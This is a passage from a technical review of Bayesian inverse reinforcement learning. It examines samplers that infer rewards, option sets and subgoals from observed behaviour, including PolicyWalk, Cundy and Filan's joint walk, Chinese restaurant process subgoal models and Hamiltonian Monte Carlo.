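Computing the likelihood of a new reward requires the Q-values of the best policy for that reward, so in principle every step involves solving a planning problem. PolicyWalk reduces this work by storing the best policy for the current reward. While the policy stays fixed, its Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so updating them takes little computation. The algorithm then checks whether any action has become better than the one the policy prescribes. It plans again only if one has, starting from the old policy, which usually needs just a few corrections.

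Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior and $N$ states, the walk comes within an error $\epsilon$ of the posterior in a number of steps that grows no faster than $N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to $1/N$. They argue that this is harmless because multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged.

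However, it does change how reliably a Boltzmann-rational person follows that policy. To describe the same person with rewards $N$ times smaller, the observer must multiply $\beta$ by $N$, and the limit in the proof then grows exponentially with $N$. In a large world, the guarantee of fast sampling therefore covers only people whose choices are close to random.

### A walk over both unknowns

Cundy and Filan extended PolicyWalk to option sets in their Procedure 2. The walk starts at a random reward and a random option set, with the value of every state set to zero. It then repeats these steps:

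1. Pick a reward $\theta_1$ and an option set $\omega_1$ at random among the neighbours of the current pair.
2. Run value iteration for the new pair, starting from the values of the current pair.
3. Compute the likelihood of the observed trips under the new pair.
4. Accept or reject the new pair, and record the result.

PolicyWalk's way of avoiding planning does not work here, because almost any change in the reward changes a Boltzmann-rational driver's choice probabilities. Value iteration is still faster when it starts from the old values, since neighbouring pairs tend to have similar values. Starting there carries a slight risk, because a pair may have more than one self-consistent solution. The computed likelihood could then depend on the path the walk took to reach the pair, and the theory behind Metropolis sampling would no longer apply.

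Procedure 2, as printed, accepts a new pair with a probability based on the likelihood and the prior over option sets alone. The correct acceptance probability is

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(D \mid \theta_1, \omega_1)\,P(\theta_1)\,P(\omega_1)}{P(D \mid \theta, \omega)\,P(\theta)\,P(\omega)} \times \frac{q(z,x)}{q(x,z)}\right\},$$

with $x = (\theta,\omega)$ and $z = (\theta_1,\omega_1)$. The printed version omits the reward prior $P(\theta)$ and the correction for unequal proposals. It includes $P(\omega)$, which makes no difference in the taxi experiment because all 697 option sets have the same prior probability.

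The reward prior makes a difference. Cundy and Filan gave equal probability to each number of penalty-free cells from zero to five, so any particular set of five cells should be far less probable than the empty set. Leaving the prior out makes all sets equally probable. The published figure of 6.7 million rewards suggests that the program stored the cells as an ordered list. If so, the effect would be larger, because every set of five cells would appear 120 times.

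| Penalty-free cells | Number of sets | Intended prior | Prior if omitted | Prior if omitted, with ordered lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16.7% | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| 1 | 25 | 16.7% | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 2 | 300 | 16.7% | 0.4% | 0.009% |
| 3 | 2,300 | 16.7% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 12,650 | 16.7% | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 53,130 | 16.7% | 77.7% | 95.2% |

The other omission depends on what counts as a neighbour, which Cundy and Filan do not define. Suppose that neighbouring option sets differ by adding or removing one option. A set with two of the 16 options has 16 neighbours, but a set with three options has only three neighbours, because the prior allows at most three options. Without the correction, the walk would visit sets of three options too rarely. Before seeing any trips, the observer would give them a probability of 43% instead of the intended 80%.

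Steps between neighbours must also let the walk reach every pair from any other. If each step changed exactly one cell and one option, the total number of free cells and options would always stay even or stay odd, and the walk could never reach half of the pairs. The observer can prevent this by choosing at random whether to change the reward, the option set or both.

The printed procedure also sets the starting pair's probability to 0.5 instead of calculating it. If each move has probability 0.4, five trips of ten moves have a likelihood of about $10^{-20}$, so the walk would almost never leave the starting pair. Cundy and Filan's results suggest that their walk did leave it, so their program probably differed from the printed procedure here, and it may also have handled the prior and the neighbours correctly.

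### The taxi experiment with unknown options

Cundy and Filan tested the method on five trips by a simulated driver with routines and $\beta = 0.8$. BIHRL had only the prior over the 697 option sets, while BIRL assumed that the driver planned one step at a time. With the correct $\beta$ for both, BIHRL gave the true reward a probability of 0.55 and BIRL gave it less than 0.03.

The observer learned a lot about the reward from only five trips, despite being uncertain about the routines, although 45% of the probability remained on wrong rewards. Even a reward with a single penalty-free cell has a prior probability of only 1 in 150, and for one with five such cells it is about 1 in 319,000.

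But the conditions were favourable. The test used the same small environment as the test with known options, the driver again fitted the model exactly, and the prior included the driver's real routines. The observer also knew $\beta$, whereas an observer of a real person would have to estimate it and might mistake a habit for carelessness. Cundy and Filan did not test a driver who had a routine outside the prior or a driver with no routines. They concluded that the method can infer the correct option set as well as the reward, but they report probabilities only for the reward.

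The taxi grid is small enough for the observer to check the random walk against the exact posterior. If planning and computing the likelihood take ten milliseconds per pair, one processor could go through all 48 million pairs in five and a half days, and a hundred could do it in 80 minutes. A version with at most two penalty-free cells has only 227,222 pairs, which would take one processor about 38 minutes. The exact posterior would reveal a missing prior or a wrong correction, which are hard to notice in the walk's output. Cundy and Filan do not report such a check.

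### Why the walk fails in larger problems

Cundy and Filan warned that their sampler would not work for much larger problems, such as finding 150 routines in Wikispeedia. One reason is the computation that planning requires. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that samplers of this kind may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times even when only the reward is unknown. If each step added or removed a routine for an article chosen at random from Wikispeedia's 4,604, the sampler would need about 41,000 steps on average to propose every article at least once. It would have to consider most articles many times, because a routine's usefulness depends on the others in the set.

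Larger steps don't solve this problem. Bajgar and colleagues note that a random walk rejects most large jumps, while small ones produce nearly identical samples. For example, replacing 50 of a player's 150 routines at random would almost always leave a set that explains the player's clicks poorly, so the sampler would reject it.

The two unknowns also depend on each other. Suppose the walk has reached a state where three penalty-free cells in the right-hand column account for the taxi driver's detours, when in fact the driver has a routine for going to work. If the walk removes a free cell first, the detours become harder to explain. If it adds the routine first, the free cells make going to work look so attractive that the driver should have done it more often. The better explanation requires both changes, but the intermediate steps look worse than the starting point. Procedure 2 can change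 a cell and an option together, but with 25 cells and 16 options, a particular combination comes up only once in 400 proposals, and two more cells must change after that.

More data can make the walk more likely to get stuck. Suppose an average trip is ten times less probable under the explanations in between than under the current one. After five trips, the walk accepts the first step towards the better explanation once in every 100,000 times it is proposed, and after ten trips, once in every ten billion. The walk may then stay near a poor explanation, which makes the observer seem certain. Running several walks from different starting points can reveal the problem if they disagree, but they may all get stuck in the same place.

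### Adding, removing and swapping options

Statisticians face a similar problem when they choose which of many variables to include in a predictive model. They often use a walk that can add, remove, or swap variables. *Extended Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Large-Scale Bayesian Variable Selection* (2020) uses all three moves and favours adding variables with higher weights. An observer of the taxi driver could likewise propose routines for frequently visited places more often, as long as the acceptance probability corrects for this.

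Exchanges are especially useful for options that do similar jobs. Suppose the walk has found the routine "go to B", but the driver has "go to work". An exchange replaces the wrong routine with the right one in a single step, whereas removing the first before adding the second would leave the detours unexplained in between.

When options come from a fixed list, adding or removing one is an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings move. Suppose the current set contains $k$ of 16 options and the walk proposes additions and removals equally often. It proposes a particular addition with probability $\tfrac12 \times 1/(16-k)$ and the reverse removal with probability $\tfrac12 \times 1/(k+1)$. The correction for an addition is therefore $(16-k)/(k+1)$, with an adjustment when the set is empty or full.

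Sampling takes more care when options have continuous parameters. For example, if each of the driver's routines has its own probability of being abandoned in traffic, a set of three routines has three parameters and a set of four has four. The observer cannot directly compare probability densities over different numbers of parameters. Peter Green solved this problem in 1995 with reversible-jump MCMC. *Bayesian computational methods* (2010) explains that the method pads the parameter spaces with extra random numbers so that their points match one to one.

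Roodaki, Bect and Fleury (2011), in *Note on the computation of the Metropolis-Hastings ratio for Birth-or-Death moves*, give the ratio for adding a component with parameters $s^*$:

$$\frac{f_{k+1}(x')}{f_k(x)} \times \frac{p_{\text{remove}}(x')}{p_{\text{add}}(x)} \times \frac{1}{q(s^*)}.$$

Here $f_k$ is the posterior density for ordered lists of $k$ components, $p_{\text{add}}$ and $p_{\text{remove}}$ are the probabilities of attempting each kind of move, and $q(s^*)$ is the density from which the walk draws the new parameters.

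This ratio is easy to get wrong. Roodaki and colleagues found that an influential 1999 paper on signal processing included an extra factor of $1/(k+1)$, and that many later papers copied the mistake. The 1999 method always added new components at the end of a list but removed them from random positions, so the moves did not undo each other. In simulations with three true components, the mistake shifted the results towards fewer components. In the taxi example, the same factor would reduce the prior probability of exactly three routines from 80% to 55%.

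Even when it can add and remove components, the walk can miss good explanations. *Austerity in MCMC Land* (2013) reports that its reversible-jump sampler for choosing variables got stuck at inferior solutions. When there are only a few option sets, it may be simpler to run a separate walk over rewards for each set and then weight the results by how well each set explains the behaviour. *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008) makes a similar suggestion for comparing a few statistical models.

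Metropolis sampling could also help when a language model generates the candidate lists of routines. The Metropolis–Hastings correction divides by the probability of proposing a list, which removes the extra weight of lists that the model generates repeatedly. However, the observer would have to compute this probability across all possible wordings of the list, which is hard, and the sampler would still miss any list that the model never generates.

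### Flattening the posterior

Tempering makes it easier to cross regions of poor explanations. The observer raises the posterior to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the posterior is unchanged, and at higher temperatures the differences between explanations shrink. An explanation that is 100,000 times less probable than its neighbour at $T = 1$ is only ten times less probable at $T = 5$.

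In parallel tempering, the observer runs several walks at different temperatures and regularly proposes that two of them exchange positions. The walks at high temperatures explore widely and pass good explanations down to the walk at $T = 1$, which supplies the samples. If walks at temperatures $T_i$ and $T_j$ are at positions $x_i$ and $x_j$, the exchange has acceptance probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \left(\frac{f(x_j)}{f(x_i)}\right)^{1/T_i - 1/T_j}\right\}.$$

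*Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality* (2026) notes that researchers often flatten only the likelihood, so the hottest walks approach the prior. For the taxi driver, a temperature of 5 then has about the same effect as seeing one average trip instead of five. An exchange requires no new planning, because the Q-values depend on the reward and the options, not the temperature. However, each additional walk must do its own planning at every step. *Population-Based Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2007) combines walks at several temperatures with moves that add and remove components.

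Sequential Monte Carlo uses a population of guesses instead. The observer draws many pairs of rewards and option sets from the prior, weights them by the likelihood of the first trip, and replaces low-weight pairs with copies of high-weight ones. A few Metropolis steps then vary the copies before the next trip. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) describes a version in which the population moves through a series of falling temperatures rather than from trip to trip.

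The initial population has to contain some reasonable guesses. Suppose the driver has no penalty-free cells and one particular option set. A random draw from the prior then has a 1 in 4,182 chance of being the right pair, so there is a 79% chance that none of 1,000 initial guesses is right. In that case, the Metropolis steps have to find the right pair, with all the difficulties described above.

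*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) used sequential Monte Carlo to model how people guess what word someone is spelling with blocks. The model uses quick associations to propose possible words, then checks whether a rational planner trying to spell each one would have made the observed moves. It infers only goals, but the same approach might work for routines, using the driver's frequent stops to propose candidates.

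### What later researchers have tried

No later work in inverse reinforcement learning appears to sample option sets and rewards jointly. Cundy and Filan's walk between neighbouring pairs seems to be the only sampler tried on this problem. Exchanges, reversible jumps, tempering and sequential Monte Carlo remain untested on it.

Some later methods learn options and rewards without sampling them together. In *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020) divide demonstrations into skills, infer a separate reward for each segment, and then construct options from the results. An error in the segmentation therefore carries over into the later stages, and the method produces a separate reward for each skill instead of one reward that explains why the person chose those skills.

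*oIRL* (2020) and *Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) train a system that uses options to imitate the demonstrator, using a second network that learns to distinguish the imitation from the real behaviour. This approach can handle more complex tasks than the taxi grid, but it produces a single fitted solution without probabilities for the alternatives.

Researchers have also extended Bayesian reward inference to other unknowns. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer rewards that depend on past events. They search for the single most probable reward using simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse candidates less often as it proceeds. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses gradient-guided sampling to infer each agent's reward together with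 a number for how much the agent cares about others. One extra number per agent is much easier to sample than an option set, because it varies continuously and the number of unknowns stays fixed.

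## Inferring subgoals when their number is unknown

Inferring routines becomes much easier if every routine has the form "head for state g", because the observer only has to infer a list of places. Cundy and Filan's taxi driver had routines of this kind, but the prior allowed at most three. Since 2012, several groups have built models with no limit on the number of places. In these models a person pursues one subgoal after another, and the observer works out which moves belong to which subgoal.

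### A prior over groupings

The observer can sort a person's moves into groups, with one subgoal for each group. The Chinese restaurant process is a prior over such groupings that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. Gershman and Blei (2011) explain the name in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*: customers enter a restaurant with infinitely many tables, and each tends to sit where many people already are. Here the customers are moves and the tables are subgoals.

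Move number $i$ joins an existing group of $c$ moves with probability $c/(i-1+\eta)$ and starts a new group with probability $\eta/(i-1+\eta)$. A larger concentration parameter $\eta$ produces more groups. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and a driver has made five moves, three towards the station and two towards a café. The sixth move joins the station group with probability 3/6, joins the café group with probability 2/6 and starts a new group with probability 1/6.

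The order of the moves makes no difference. With $\eta = 1$, the probability that the first two moves share a subgoal and the third has its own is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. The probability that the first and third share a subgoal and the second has its own is also 1/6. In general, a grouping $z$ of $N$ moves into $K$ groups of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_K$ has probability

$$P(z) = \frac{\eta^K \prod_{k=1}^{K} (n_k - 1)!}{\prod_{i=1}^{N} (i - 1 + \eta)}.$$

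This property, called exchangeability, simplifies the computation because the observer can treat any move as if it came last. It is also unrealistic, because a driver who changes destination at every junction has the same prior probability as one who finishes one errand before starting the next, as long as the groups have the same sizes.

The expected number of groups grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of moves. With $\eta = 1$, it is 2.9 for 10 moves, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000.

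However, the inferred number of groups may be unreliable. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) proved that when the data come from a single normal distribution, the posterior probability of one group under this kind of prior goes to 0 as the data grow. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), they showed that the posterior also fails to settle on the true number for many other kinds of data. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) shows that inferring $\eta$ from the data can recover the true number if the groups are far enough apart, whereas a fixed $\eta$ still fails. These theorems concern independent data points, which moves along a path are not. But the subgoal models that use this prior usually fix $\eta$ in advance, so they may well report a few subgoals too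 many.

### One subgoal for each move

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined this prior with Bayesian reward inference. They replaced one complicated reward with several very simple ones. Each subgoal has a reward function that is positive at a single state and zero everywhere else. Every observed move belongs to one subgoal, and the person chooses the move by a Boltzmann rule, using the Q-values of the best policy for reaching that subgoal. If $z_i$ is the group of move $i$ and $g_j$ is the subgoal of group $j$, the posterior is

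$$P(z, g \mid D) \propto P(z) \prod_{j} P(g_j) \prod_{i} P(a_i \mid s_i, g_{z_i}).$$

Even ten moves have 115,975 possible groupings, so Michini and How used Gibbs sampling. This form of MCMC changes one unknown at a time and draws its new value from the exact distribution given all the others, so there is no proposal to reject. Each sweep has two parts:

1. For every move, the sampler weights each existing group by the number of other moves in it, times the probability of the move under that group's subgoal. A new group gets weight $\eta$ times the probability of the move under a subgoal from the prior. The sampler then draws a group in proportion to these weights.
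2. For every group, the sampler weights each candidate subgoal by its prior probability times the probabilities of all the moves in the group, and draws one.

The taxi driver's habitual detour can serve as an example. The taxi starts two cells north of B, goes one cell east and two south to the workplace, and then goes one cell west to B. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the driver takes one of the best moves towards the current subgoal 90% of the time and one of the other moves 10% of the time, with the moves in each group equally likely.

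| Move | Probability if heading for the workplace | Probability if heading for B |
|---|---|---|
| East | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| South | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| South | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| West | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Suppose the sampler has put the east move and the second south move in the workplace group and the west move in the B group, and is about to reassign the first south move. With $\eta = 1$, the workplace group has weight 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the B group has weight 0.45. A new group has weight 0.46, the average probability of the move over the five cells on the route. The sampler therefore picks the workplace group 66% of the time and each of the others 17% of the time. The assignment will keep changing between sweeps because going south makes sense for both destinations.

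Suppose the workplace group contains the first three moves and the sampler redraws its subgoal. The workplace has weight 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the other four cells on the route have a combined weight of 0.02, so the sampler keeps the workplace 94% of the time. Michini and How's published formula for this step adds the probabilities of the moves instead of multiplying them, which would lower the figure to 38%. A product follows from the model's assumptions, and later versions use one.

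Michini and How limited the candidate subgoals to places the person had visited. This greatly reduces computation, but it assumes that the person eventually reached every subgoal. A driver who set out for the station but gave up halfway would violate this assumption.

### Planning only once

The joint sampler had to plan again for every new pair of reward and option set, partly because changing one option changes the value of the others. In Michini and How's model, the value of heading for one subgoal does not depend on the other subgoals, so their algorithm can plan once for each candidate subgoal, store the results and look them up while sampling.

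In their comparison, this preparation took 15.3 seconds, compared with about half a second for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Each iteration then took 0.21 seconds instead of 3.27, so the subgoal method had taken less total time after five iterations. A run of 100 iterations would take 36 seconds instead of 328. Michini and How had not optimised any of the programs, so the times indicate only the general pattern.

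They tested the method on 20-by-20 grids with simulated demonstrators. In one test the demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn, and the most probable subgoals in the sample matched the true ones after 100 iterations. In another, the demonstrator went round a loop of four subgoals and returned to the start. The method found all four subgoals, but three earlier algorithms failed on this test because they infer a single reward that depends only on the current state. Such a reward cannot explain why the demonstrator leaves a place at the beginning and wants to be there at the end.

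When a single reward generated the behaviour, making the subgoal assumption false, the method still predicted the demonstrator's moves about as well as the other methods did. However, the simulated demonstrators all made optimal decisions, unlike real people.

### Using where and when each move happened

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) traced several weaknesses of this model to exchangeability. The model cannot sensibly predict what a person will do in a new place. If 60% of a driver's moves belonged to the station group, the model gives the station about a 60% chance of being the current subgoal everywhere, even on a road that the driver only used to reach the airport. The model also has trouble telling a stray move from a real change of plan, because it does not take into account whether the moves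 just before and after had the same subgoal.

A 2015 follow-up by Michini and colleagues ordered the inferred subgoals and turned them into options. But it did so after the inference, so it could not correct a bad grouping. It also required a single ordered record, so it could not combine unaligned trajectories from several people.

Another weakness comes from the Boltzmann rule. Šošić and colleagues considered a path that leads straight up through a grid. The natural guess is a subgoal above the path, but the original model gave too much probability to the corners and the top edge. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is, so it can collect a reward at the edge more often, which raises the Q-values for subgoals there. Increasing the assumed reward at a subgoal also makes the agent seem more skilled, even though the task is no easier.

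Their solution was to rescale the Q-values in each state so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1:

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a \mid g) = \frac{Q(s,a \mid g) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a' \mid g)}{\max_{a'} Q(s,a' \mid g) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a' \mid g)}.$$

With $\beta = 3$, the person then takes the best action about 20 times as often as the worst, whatever the size of the reward. This makes subgoals easier to locate, but it discards information about how much each choice matters. Under this rule, the person chooses just as carefully when the worst action wastes a second as when it wastes an hour, so the rule is better suited to inferring where someone is going than how strongly they care.

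Šošić and colleagues replaced the Chinese restaurant process with a distance-dependent version to take context into account. Each item links to another item or to itself, and items joined by a chain of links form a group. Links between nearby items are more likely. For example, if the weight of a link halves with every second between two moves, a move is 512 times as likely to link to one that is one second away as to one that is ten seconds away.

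The method has two versions. The spatial version groups states and measures distance by the expected number of steps from one to another. It gives each state a single subgoal, which suits a person whose aims stay the same. The temporal version groups moves by when they happened, so a driver who crosses the same junction on the way to work and on the way home can have a different subgoal each time. In both versions, changing one link can split a group or merge two, so the sampler can regroup many items in a single step and explores the possibilities faster.

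The researchers tested the temporal version on eight tasks that they recorded by guiding a robot arm by hand. They labeled the true subgoals themselves and measured how far the inferred subgoals were from these labels. The typical error was more than 70% lower than with the original model. The two models differ in both the choice rule and the prior, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The labels were also somewhat subjective near transitions between subgoals.

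In random environments with 100 states, the original model did well when few states had rewards but got worse as that number grew. The spatial version beat all the alternatives, even when many states had rewards and a few subgoals could no longer summarise the task. Using spatial information during inference also worked better than adding it afterwards.

Both versions still need a discrete set of states and a separate plan for every candidate subgoal. *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (Maske, Kieson and colleagues, 2016) used a model excavator and avoided sampling by starting a new group whenever a point lay too far from every existing group. This is faster but gives only one grouping, without probabilities.

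In *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, Willibald and Lee (2025) define each of a robot's skills by a subgoal and limits on quantities such as force. In an earlier method with such limits, the number of planning problems could grow exponentially with the number of quantities. Willibald and Lee infer the limits separately, so the amount of planning does not depend on the number of limits.

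### What people infer from a detour

Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, asked whether people infer subgoals in a similar way. Their participants watched workers walk through a simulated warehouse with nine items in three rows. Each job had one destination and one or more lists of items that a worker might have to deliver there. Each list had at most one item from each row. Workers could also pick up extra items if this added no steps.

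The 29 participants each judged 22 jobs. For each job, they saw eight paths and decided how many lists there were and which items were on each. The model applied the Chinese restaurant process to whole paths, so paths in the same group shared a list. The researchers compared it with three simpler models by correlating each model's predictions with the share of participants who chose each list.

| Model | How it infers the lists | Correlation with people |
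|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric subgoal model | Groups paths that could share a list | 0.973 |
| Independent | Explains each path separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | Assumes that every item along a path was on the list | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Counts how many paths contain all the items on a list | 0.267 |

A high correlation is easier to achieve here because most of the 63 possible lists for each job are implausible to anyone who sees the paths. But the simpler models had the same advantage and did much worse. The paths also followed the rules that the model assumes, which the participants had learned in training. The result is good evidence that people share information between paths when they infer subgoals, though only in a very simple setting.

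Detours were especially informative, because a single one is almost conclusive evidence that the worker wanted something off the direct route. Each step in the model subtracts 2 points, so a detour of two extra steps subtracts 4. With the study's setting of $\beta = 6$, a worker with no reason to make the detour would be about 26 billion ($e^{24}$) times less likely to step that way than to take a direct step. If an item on the list lies in that direction, the same step is part of the best route and carries no penalty.

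The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how careful the observer thinks the person is. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same detour would be only about 7 times less likely without a subgoal than with one. Eight such independent detours would still give a likelihood ratio of almost 9 million.

An item on a direct route gives weaker evidence, because the worker might have passed it by chance. Suppose a direct route passes an item a third of the time. If one worker passes it, the odds that it was on the list rise by a factor of 3, but if eight workers on the same job all pass it, the odds rise by a factor of 6,561. In one job without detours, both the participants and the model correctly inferred two lists of one item each.

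The independent model cannot use this kind of repetition, but the nonparametric model relies on it heavily. Its concentration parameter is only 0.015, so before seeing any paths it assigns a 96% probability to all eight having the same list. It therefore adds a second list only if one list explains the paths badly.

Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that watches a worker, guesses which items the worker needs and fetches one of them. The worker earned 100 points for finishing a job and lost 2 for every step. A helper that used the nonparametric model did almost as well as one that knew the true lists, even after learning from only a few paths. Helpers that used the simpler models earned less, and their results varied more with the paths they learned from. The simulated workers always took the best route, so the test does not show how well the helper would work with people who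 don't.

### Skills shared between demonstrations

People are often trying to do more than reach a single place. Someone parking a car wants to reach the space and stay clear of other cars. In 2015, Ranchod and colleagues described a model in which each skill has its own reward function, and demonstrations can share skills. For example, two drivers' trips might both include following a motorway, but one also includes parking and the other refuelling.

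The Chinese restaurant process puts each item in exactly one group, so it cannot represent demonstrations that use several skills each. Ranchod and colleagues instead used a beta process, which lets each demonstration use its own subset of a shared, unlimited set of skills. The more demonstrations already use a skill, the more likely the next one is to use it. For instance, if two of the first three drivers parked, the fourth would park with probability 2/4. Within a demonstration, a hidden Markov model describes when the person switches between skills.

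The sampler changes the number of skills with birth and death moves, which propose adding a skill to a demonstration or removing one. These moves take a lot of computation because a new skill needs a reward function. Šošić and colleagues note that a single Gibbs step requires several rounds of inverse reinforcement learning, and each round requires planning. If each sweep updates ten skills and each update takes 20 planning runs, a thousand sweeps would need 200,000 planning runs. Michini and How's method avoids this repeated planning by using simple subgoals instead of richer rewards, and needs at most 400 runs on a grid of 400 cells.

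### Where the samplers get stuck

Similar models can group whole demonstrations by their underlying reward, which helps when the data come from several people who want different things. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) introduced such a model, and its sampler uses the gradient of the posterior to propose better rewards. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) presented a version that can run on many processors, but its proposals are purely random.

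Simulated people moved around a 10 by 10 grid of coloured objects. Some wanted to be near red objects, and others near blue ones. From 20 paths of 20 steps each, the sampler grouped the people perfectly after 500 sweeps, scoring 1.0 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance. With a third type of person, who liked black objects, it scored 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another.

Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the low scores to overlapping behaviour. The first grid had no blue objects, so people who liked blue could only avoid red, and their paths resembled those of people who liked black. The second grid had all three colours, but many paths still overlapped. They report that the sampler found three groups in every run, though they also say it kept three groups only briefly on the second grid.

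The sampler got stuck most clearly on the easier problem with two types. After 300 sweeps, it had settled on three groups and a score of 0.46 with concentration parameters of 1, 3 and 5. Someone who stopped there might have taken this agreement as confirmation that the grouping was correct. With a concentration parameter of 5, the sampler needed up to 500 sweeps to reach the correct grouping.

A Gibbs sampler can get stuck like this because it reassigns one path at a time. To split a group of 20 paths into two groups of 10, it first has to give one path a group of its own, even though the prior favours large groups. In this version, the new group also starts with a random set of 16 reward weights, which will rarely fit the path well. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest adding moves that split or merge whole groups.

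In a simulation, researchers can tell sticking from overlap because they know the true grouping and can compare its posterior probability with that of the grouping the sampler found. If the true grouping is much more probable, the sampler is stuck; otherwise, the paths do not contain enough information. Katupilla and Lakshminath do not report this comparison for the three types, so sticking may have contributed to the low scores.

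Increasing the number of processors from one to eight cut the time for 100 sweeps from 41 seconds to 8.6, but the score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor adjusted the rewards slightly differently, and the program then treated nearly identical rewards as separate groups. With 16 processors, it ended up with 16 to 18 groups for two types of people. The fault is in how the program combines results, and updating all the rewards in one place should fix it.

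### From subgoals to options

Michini and How suggested that each inferred subgoal could become an option whose policy is the best way to reach it. A usable option also needs starting states and a stopping rule. Cockcroft and colleagues learned these by drawing boundaries around the states where each inferred skill began and ended, and demonstrated the result in a simple four-room world. In *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022) learned options from expert trajectories without fixing their number in advance, but they aimed to reproduce skills rather than infer what the expert wants.

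Even with these additions, subgoals and options explain behaviour differently. In the models above, the person pursues a subgoal and is rewarded for reaching it, whereas an option may be a shortcut that the person does not value at all. An observer who applied a subgoal model to the taxi driver would probably find the workplace, but would wrongly conclude that the driver wants to go there. The driver goes that way only because the route is familiar. A machine that acted on this conclusion might send the taxi past the workplace even when it could offer an easy direct route.

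The subgoal models also lack an overall reward that explains why a person picks one subgoal over another. Under the Chinese restaurant process, a subgoal is likely if it has been common so far, regardless of how useful it is for the current journey. Nakahashi and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices should depend on how efficient each sequence of subgoals is compared with the alternatives. BIHRL includes this comparison but requires repeated planning. Pursuing a subgoal and taking a habitual shortcut can produce exactly the same moves, so an observer may need more than a record of the route to tell them apart.

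## Hamiltonian and variational methods

Cundy and Filan hoped in 2018 that two more sophisticated methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and variational inference, would make large spaces of option sets manageable. HMC is a form of MCMC that makes long moves using the gradient of the log-probability (its slope in every direction). Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. Researchers have since used both to infer rewards much faster, but for agents whose available actions the observer already knows. Nobody appears to have used either to infer option sets and rewards together. A gradient requires unknowns that vary smoothly, as rewards can, but option sets change in discrete steps, by gaining or losing whole routines.

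### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

A random walk rejects most large jumps, and it rejects more of them as the number of unknowns grows. Suppose the posterior covers 100 independent rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the walk changes every reward by a random amount of about 0.5, it will accept only about 1% of its proposals.

HMC borrows an idea from physics. Picture the posterior as a landscape in which probable rewards lie in the valleys, and the current guess as a ball. Let $x$ be the position of the ball, $p$ its momentum and $f(x)$ the posterior density, up to a constant. Each move has four stages:

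1. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum from a normal distribution for every unknown.
2. Let it roll for several small steps of length $\varepsilon$. In each step, update the momentum, then the position, then the momentum again:
$$p \leftarrow p + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla \log f(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon p, \qquad p \leftarrow p + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla \log f(x).$$
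3. Compute the energy $H = -\log f(x) + \tfrac12 \sum p^2$ at the start and at the end, and accept the new position with probability $\min\{1, \exp(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}})\}$.
4. Record the position and discard the momentum.

A ball without friction keeps the same energy, so HMC would accept every move if it simulated the motion exactly. The small steps introduce an error, which the acceptance rule corrects. For a single reward with a standard deviation of 1, a ball that starts at −1 with momentum 1 reaches 1.37 after four steps of length 0.5. Its energy rises from 1 to 1.027, so the move has a 97% chance of acceptance. With 100 such rewards, four steps of the same length have about a 77% chance of acceptance and typically change each reward by 1.7.

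If the ball rolls for too long, it heads back towards where it started, which wastes computation. A popular version called the no-U-turn sampler stops the ball when it begins to turn back. Bajgar and colleagues used this sampler in their 2024 work on reward inference.

### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

HMC needs a gradient at every small step. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, this would normally mean solving the planning problem at every small step too, because the likelihood depends on the Q-values and the sampler proposes rewards. Bajgar and colleagues avoided this with an algorithm called ValueWalk, which proposes Q-values and works out the rewards from them:

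$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This is the equation for optimal Q-values, rearranged. Suppose a turn has a Q-value of 8 and leads to a junction where the best Q-value is 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for the turn must be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. Computing Q-values from rewards takes much longer, because each junction's value depends on the values of others. With the same $\gamma$, value iteration needs about 66 passes over all the states to guarantee that its error shrinks a thousandfold.

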